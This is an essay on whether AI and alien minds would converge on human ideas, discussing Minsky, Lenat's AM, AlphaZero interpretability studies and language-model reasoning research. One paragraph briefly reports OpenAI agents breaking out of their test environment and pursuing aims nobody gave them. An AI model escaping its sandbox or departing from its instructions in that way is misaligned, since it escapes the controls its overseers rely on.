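*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, by Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes two separate scales for grading mathematical results involving AI. One measures how much of the mathematics the AI produced, from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work. The other measures the result's significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. Tao's public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems also separates solutions that AI produced alone from those in which people took part.

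Both scales grade solutions, so a system could do very well on them without choosing a question. Feng and his colleagues classed one of their system's papers as essentially autonomous, although the question it answered came from earlier work by people.

Their own experiments with Erdős problems show that even understanding a given question can take judgement. Experts graded 200 of the system's answers and found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant. Most of the other 50 relied on careless wording that made the problem easy. A mathematician who knows why Erdős asked the question would see that such an answer misses the point. Players of ARC-AGI-3 similarly have to work out a goal that nobody states.

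To rate how well a system chooses problems, researchers would have to follow its questions for years, as Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi followed their students. They would have to count the questions that other researchers found worth pursuing and the ones that led nowhere.

AI agents have sometimes pursued aims that nobody gave them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), for example, mentions OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Whether or not such an aim counts as the agent's own, pursuing it shows only that the agent can depart from its instructions. It doesn't show whether the agent could choose better research problems than the ones people give it.

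## What computer problem-solving shows about alien intelligence

Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, expected intelligent extraterrestrials to think much as we do, even though nobody on Earth chose their problems or supplied their methods. He based this partly on what computers had done, and concluded that we could converse with extraterrestrials if they wanted to cooperate. He called his arguments "very weak" and asked readers to pretend that things were clearer than they are.

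Minsky declined to define intelligence precisely, and used the word for the ability to solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. Any creature that solves such problems has limited time, space and materials, and he thought these limits would push different species towards the same ideas.

### Economy and sparseness

One of Minsky's arguments is that thinking in terms of objects is economical. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion. A creature that stored whole scenes would never meet the same one twice, so it could never learn from experience. If it groups features into objects, it can recognise part of a scene and reuse what it learned before. He made a similar argument for causes, goals and subgoals, which let a creature work on one part of a problem at a time.

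His other argument is that simple useful ideas are sparse. The number of short sets of rules is limited, so creatures that try simple ideas first will keep finding the same few. He thought that when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will usually be identical.

Minsky's main example was arithmetic. Suppose we try to leave out the number 4. Then 2 + 2 has to be, say, 5, which makes 5 an even number, and 7 and 9 as well. By the time everything is consistent, we have only renamed the numbers. Or suppose we treat 139 and 145 as the same number. Then 6 must be zero, and 4 + 5 must be 3. Minsky said that such systems are useless for keeping track of real things. That is too strong, since we count hours on a clock with one.

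As a schoolboy, Minsky also tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. He decided that no such arithmetic exists, though he allowed that the complex numbers in effect have four signs. By that standard, there is also an arithmetic with three. Its signs are three arrows drawn from a point, 120 degrees apart. One step along each of them adds up to zero, as +1 and −1 do, and multiplying two arrows means adding their angles. Addition and multiplication then obey the usual laws. So there is a system closer to ordinary arithmetic than Minsky thought. But it is part of the complex numbers, which mathematicians had already reached by another route, and that is roughly what he would have predicted.

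Minsky supported all this with three pieces of evidence from computing, and people had supplied very different amounts in each:

| Evidence | What people supplied | What the machines produced |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Turing machines | The form of the rules | A row of symbols that keeps getting longer |
| The General Problem Solver (GPS) | A general method modelled on people, and hints for each task | Solutions to puzzles |
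| AM | 115 concepts, about 250 heuristics, and a programming language close to mathematics | Numbers, primes and conjectures about them |

### A few thousand tiny machines

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its rules specify what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on its current internal state and the symbol it reads. Minsky set out to explore every possible machine of this kind, starting with the simplest. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he got through the first few thousand. Some stopped. Many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. All the others repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer.

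Minsky called these "A-machines" and regarded them as the seeds of arithmetic. He expected machines that count in some other way to be far more complicated and to appear much later in the list, so any evolving mind would come across the A-machines first.

This is the best of his three pieces of evidence, because nobody gave the machines a problem or selected them for counting. But its scope is very narrow. A machine with two symbols and two states needs four rules, and each rule can take 12 forms (two symbols to write, two directions, and three choices of what to do next, including stopping). That makes 12⁴, or 20,736, possible machines. With three states, there are nearly 17 million.

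People also supplied the tape. Turing designed his machine in 1936 as an idealised version of a person calculating on paper. If a device that writes on a tape doesn't stop, erase or loop, writing more is about the simplest thing left for it to do. A growing row of marks is a start on arithmetic, but the machine doesn't use the row to count anything and is far from being able to add.

Stephen Wolfram came to nearly the opposite conclusion after surveying a different family of tiny programs, called cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes colour according to its own colour and its neighbours'. In *A New Kind of Science*, he argued that sophisticated computation is very common among such programs, but that it is hard to find systems whose details happen to be similar enough to ours for us to recognise what they do as intelligent. He thought we would find systems that count as intelligent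 if we made our definition even slightly more general.

Wolfram's conclusion doesn't refute Minsky's, since counting may still be among the first useful things that most searchers find. But the two surveys suggest that what a searcher finds early depends on the kind of programs it searches through, and we don't know which kind an alien brain would resemble.

### The bird's nest and the borrowed method

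An A-machine would not be intelligent by Minsky's own standard. He denied that nest-building birds are intelligent, because the "nest-machine" that an oriole's genes build in its brain evolved slowly and can't solve a wide range of new problems. A person might need several years to work out how to build an oriole's nest, he said, but no oriole could learn it at all without that inherited machinery. The counting machines are even narrower. They can be evidence about which ideas are easy to find, but that evidence doesn't depend on any machine being intelligent.

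GPS is less narrow than the oriole because it can work on many different puzzles. Minsky admitted that he couldn't prove that every intelligent alien would use GPS's principle of replacing a hard problem with easier ones. But he knew of no comparably powerful idea and saw no sign of one coming.

Newell and Simon had modelled this method on people, so we can learn about aliens only from its success, and we can't learn much from that. A Martian who solved the three-disk Tower of Hanoi in seven moves would have to make the same moves as GPS, but could find them differently.

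Since 1985, people have also found the rival methods that Minsky couldn't foresee. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win. It doesn't list the differences between a position and checkmate or set itself the subgoal of removing one. Its estimate gives it something like a sense of progress towards a goal, which Minsky regarded as the most general requirement for solving problems. So his general claim about progress has held up better than his claim about the method in GPS.

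### How AM reached the primes

Minsky's reference list describes AM as a program that discovered many principles of arithmetic during an evolutionary search. If that description were complete, AM would be much better evidence than GPS, because nobody had given it arithmetic as a problem. Its starting concepts covered sets, lists and operations on them, but not numbers.

Douglas Lenat's program AM kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and attached reasons to each task. It used those reasons to set each task's priority and always did the highest-priority task next. Heuristics proposed the tasks and helped carry them out. In *AM article for AI Handbook*, Lenat (1979) describes one heuristic that proposed a less restrictive version of a concept if AM found very few examples of it, and another that proposed looking at a function's inverse if the function had turned out to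 be interesting.

AM derived numbers from the concept of equality. It tested random pairs of objects and found that very few were equal, so it tried to generalise the concept. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. AM dropped the condition about first items, which left a test of whether the lists have the same length. It also tried dropping the other condition instead, which left a test of whether the lists begin with the same item. AM then looked for a standard form that any two lists of the same length would share. It found one by replacing every item with the letter T, so that any list of four things became T T T T. These rows of T's were its numbers. Putting two rows together is addition, and removing one T is subtracting 1.

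*Results* (1976), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, lists the tasks in perhaps AM's best run. Once AM had multiplication, it examined the inverse, which breaks a number into factors, and then divisors. It looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. Those with exactly two divisors are the primes. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, such as 49, and their square roots all had two divisors. AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. The same heuristics, applied to addition, led to Goldbach's conjecture.

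Some of AM's results support Minsky. AM reached multiplication by four routes, including repeated addition and pairing every member of one set with every member of another. The sparseness argument predicts this kind of convergence. Lenat also tried replacing the ratings he had given the 115 starting concepts with a single value. AM then took about three times as long to reach each major discovery, but it made mostly the same discoveries in the same order.

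AM's search also led to numbers with unusually *many* divisors. Lenat counted a result about them among AM's few novel ideas, apparently without knowing that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long study of such numbers in 1915. If Lenat didn't know about them, he can't have deliberately steered AM towards them, so they are better evidence of convergence than the primes are.

### How much of AM's arithmetic was already there

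Lenat's thesis says that AM received no help from the user during its best run, but the list of tasks shows that the user supplied procedures for finding square roots, factors and divisors. The help was modest, because AM already had slow ways of finding all three, but the search for divisors led AM to the primes.

Lenat also credited AM with more new concepts in later reports. The thesis estimated that a run produced 185 new concepts: 25 very good, 100 acceptable and 60 bad. With the original 115, AM had 300 at the end. By 1979, Lenat was claiming about 300 *new* concepts, half of them well known in mathematics. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* claimed that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis's total of 185 new ones.

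Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM to illustrate a general complaint that much research in artificial intelligence consisted of impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was unclear. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about aliens, because readers who can't tell which parts of the program produced its results can't tell how close to arithmetic its designer started it.

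In *EURISKO*, Lenat explained that his program AM had worked by making small changes to pieces of code in LISP, a programming language. These changes often produced worthwhile mathematical concepts only because of a deep relationship between LISP and mathematics, which the language's inventor, John McCarthy, had built in. For example, getting from the concept of equality to the concept of number takes only one deletion in LISP. In another language, the same step might require rewriting the whole definition, and a random deletion might produce nonsense.

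Lenat's next project is good evidence that he was right. He tried to have a program discover new heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. The heuristics were also written in LISP, but LISP has no special relationship with heuristics, and small changes to them almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. He made progress only after designing a new language in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense. This work led Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, to ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) concluded from it that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and what they mean. Haase also noted that AM's apparent promise had not been fulfilled, since no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed it.

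AM shows that arithmetic is easy to reach from LISP, but people designed LISP with mathematics in mind. A defender of Minsky could reply that aliens would probably also discover the few very simple operations LISP rests on. They might, but Minsky's argument was meant to give us a reason to believe this, and AM can't provide one because it started with those operations.

### Martians and a jellyfish

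Aliens could share our arithmetic and still divide up the world differently. Dreyfus thought that our bodily needs make some things stand out to us more than others. If he was right, Minsky's argument that a mind must group features into objects doesn't establish which groups an alien would form. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligence living in a solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific. It would feel motion, temperature and pressure but never meet separate objects, so it might have no reason to count. Minsky could answer that even the jellyfish must recognise something that recurs, if only its own pulses, or it couldn't learn. He could also doubt that it would ever build a spaceship. Both replies are reasonable, but an alien could still be able to count and rarely think of doing so.

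Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, imagine aliens to whom we seem no more intelligent than fish seem to us. Such aliens would not take our numbers, equations or art as signs of intelligence. Szocik and Abylkasymova suggest that human intelligence evolved to make up for our lack of claws, armour and other natural defences, and that aliens might have biological adaptations for problems we have to think about.

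This is possible, but much of it doesn't conflict with Minsky. If an alien solves its problems with inherited equipment, as an oriole does, Minsky would say it isn't using intelligence. He also conceded that aliens who had evolved far beyond us might have concerns we couldn't understand. The disagreement is about aliens who have built spacecraft but can't find any meaning in a list of primes. Szocik and Abylkasymova ask readers to suppose such aliens exist, and they give reasons why alien science might differ from ours. They don't explain how anyone could build a spacecraft without something equivalent to arithmetic.

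Even if aliens think very differently from us, they could be just as intelligent. Block imagined that we meet Martians whose behaviour we can't distinguish from our own. We trade with them, contribute to their journals and enjoy their movies. Then Martian and human psychologists compare notes and discover that the two species have very different mental machinery. The difference is like that between two designs for a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. One design reasons directly in English, while the other first translates every sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which adds work but simplifies the rules of reasoning. Block thought that denying the Martians intelligence because of such a difference would be "crude human chauvinism".

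This is consistent with his verdict on the machine with recorded replies, because he never required intelligent processing to resemble ours. His Martians also show that the claim that aliens would "think like us" is vague. His two designs work alike at a coarse level, since both represent sentences and apply rules to them, but they have little in common at a finer level. Minsky's claims about goals and objects are at the coarse level.

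Turing had made a similar allowance for machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "very strong", because such a machine could be intelligent and still fail the imitation game. He answered that we needn't worry about it if some machine can play the game well. Failing therefore proves little, even though passing is a good sign. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. If that mistake is deliberate, the respondent is hiding an ability in order to seem human, as an alien would have to do.

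Searle accepted that Martians might have minds despite their different chemistry, but he thought no program could show it. If Martians turned out to solve problems by the same procedures as GPS, he could agree that they had the procedures and still ask whether they understood anything. A list of primes arriving by radio wouldn't settle the question either, since an unmanned probe could send one. His argument counts against treating shared procedures as shared thoughts, though it is compatible with Minsky's claim that aliens would use subgoals.

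Searle's Martians also cause a problem for him. If they have minds, something about their brains must produce those minds, as our brains produce ours. It can't be the chemistry, because theirs is different. If it is the way their brains are organised, critics will ask why a computer couldn't be organised the same way. Searle could say that the two kinds of brain share a causal power, but he never identified that power, so nobody could check whether a Martian had it.

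### What AlphaZero learned about chess

A better test of Minsky's idea would be to give a machine a hard problem without human solutions, let it learn, and then look inside it to see whether it had arrived at the same ideas as humans. Studying AlphaZero comes fairly close to this, since it learned chess without human games or advice about what makes a position good.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in the program's network. They scored a large number of positions on concepts that people use, such as material balance, king safety and threats of checkmate. They then tried to predict these scores from the numbers inside the network, using only a simple formula. As training went on, they could predict many of the scores well. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games from different stages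 of training. He judged that the program learned what the pieces were worth before it learned to handle attacks on the king, which is roughly the order in which people teach chess.

This is much stronger evidence than GPS, because nobody had told AlphaZero that the king's safety matters. But the researchers looked only for human concepts, so their method couldn't have found any others. A formula may also extract a fact from the network that the network doesn't use. And AlphaZero didn't retrace human history in every respect. People started with a narrow range of opening moves and tried more over the centuries, while AlphaZero started by trying everything and narrowed its choices.

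In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and several of the same researchers looked for chess knowledge that people lacked. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for patterns in the network that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and if it seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and tried some new positions. All four did better after studying the moves.

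Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. The researchers had also thrown out any pattern that another network couldn't learn, so we can't learn from the experiment how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could never grasp. It does show that a mind can have ideas that differ from ours and still teach us some of them. Minsky wanted to show that we could communicate with aliens, and this result helps his case more than finding that AlphaZero had all the same ideas as people would have.

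Both experiments depend on a problem that people invented. AlphaZero and Kramnik had the same board, pieces and definition of winning, and an alien would have none of these. So the chess results support the claim that different solvers tend to find similar ideas *when they face the same problem*. Whether aliens would face the same problems depends on their bodies and their planet, and Dreyfus's point about needs fully applies here.

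Solvers can agree on the answers to a problem but use different methods. The small network that learned to add by rotating around a circle gets the same sums as a child who counts on her fingers. Minsky was probably right that anyone who adds will agree with us about the sums, but they may not add the way we do.

### Aliens brought up on human writing

Language models seem to offer richer evidence than chess programs because they deal with many more subjects, but they learned from human writing. If a model divides a problem into subgoals, it may have picked up the habit from the millions of people who described doing so. Copying is a possible explanation whenever a model solves a problem as people do. Unhuman methods are stronger evidence, because copying can't easily explain them in a model trained on so much human writing.

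Minyoung Huh and colleagues revived something like Minsky's view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that the better a language model is, the more often the captions it represents as similar belong to pictures that image models also represent as similar. They suggested that different networks are converging on one description of the world, because there are few ways to do many tasks well at once. They acknowledged that the agreement they measured was still fairly low. People had also taken the pictures and written the captions, so both kinds of model learned from people's choices about what to show and how to describe it.

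Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the analogy program Copycat with Douglas Hofstadter, takes the differences more seriously. In her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she argued that researchers who test AI should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists can't assume that a right answer means what it would from an adult human. The horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until a psychologist found in 1907 that he was responding to tiny movements by his questioners.

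Martha Lewis and Mitchell applied similar caution to Copycat's letter-string problems. They shuffled the alphabet, told people and models the new order, and asked them to change strings of letters in the same kinds of ways. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did noticeably worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models struggled to count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, not to draw the analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run a program to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people did.

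In a 2025 study of visual puzzles, Mitchell and others asked people and AI models to give both an answer and the rule they had used. OpenAI's o3 got about as many answers right as people when it received the puzzles as text. But more of its rules relied on superficial features, such as the particular numbers that stood for colours, while people more often described objects and their relations. The superficial rules still often gave the right answer. Newer models may rely on such features less. If they do, the most likely reasons will be the training their makers gave them and the human text used in it, so the change would tell us little about a mind that developed without human influence.
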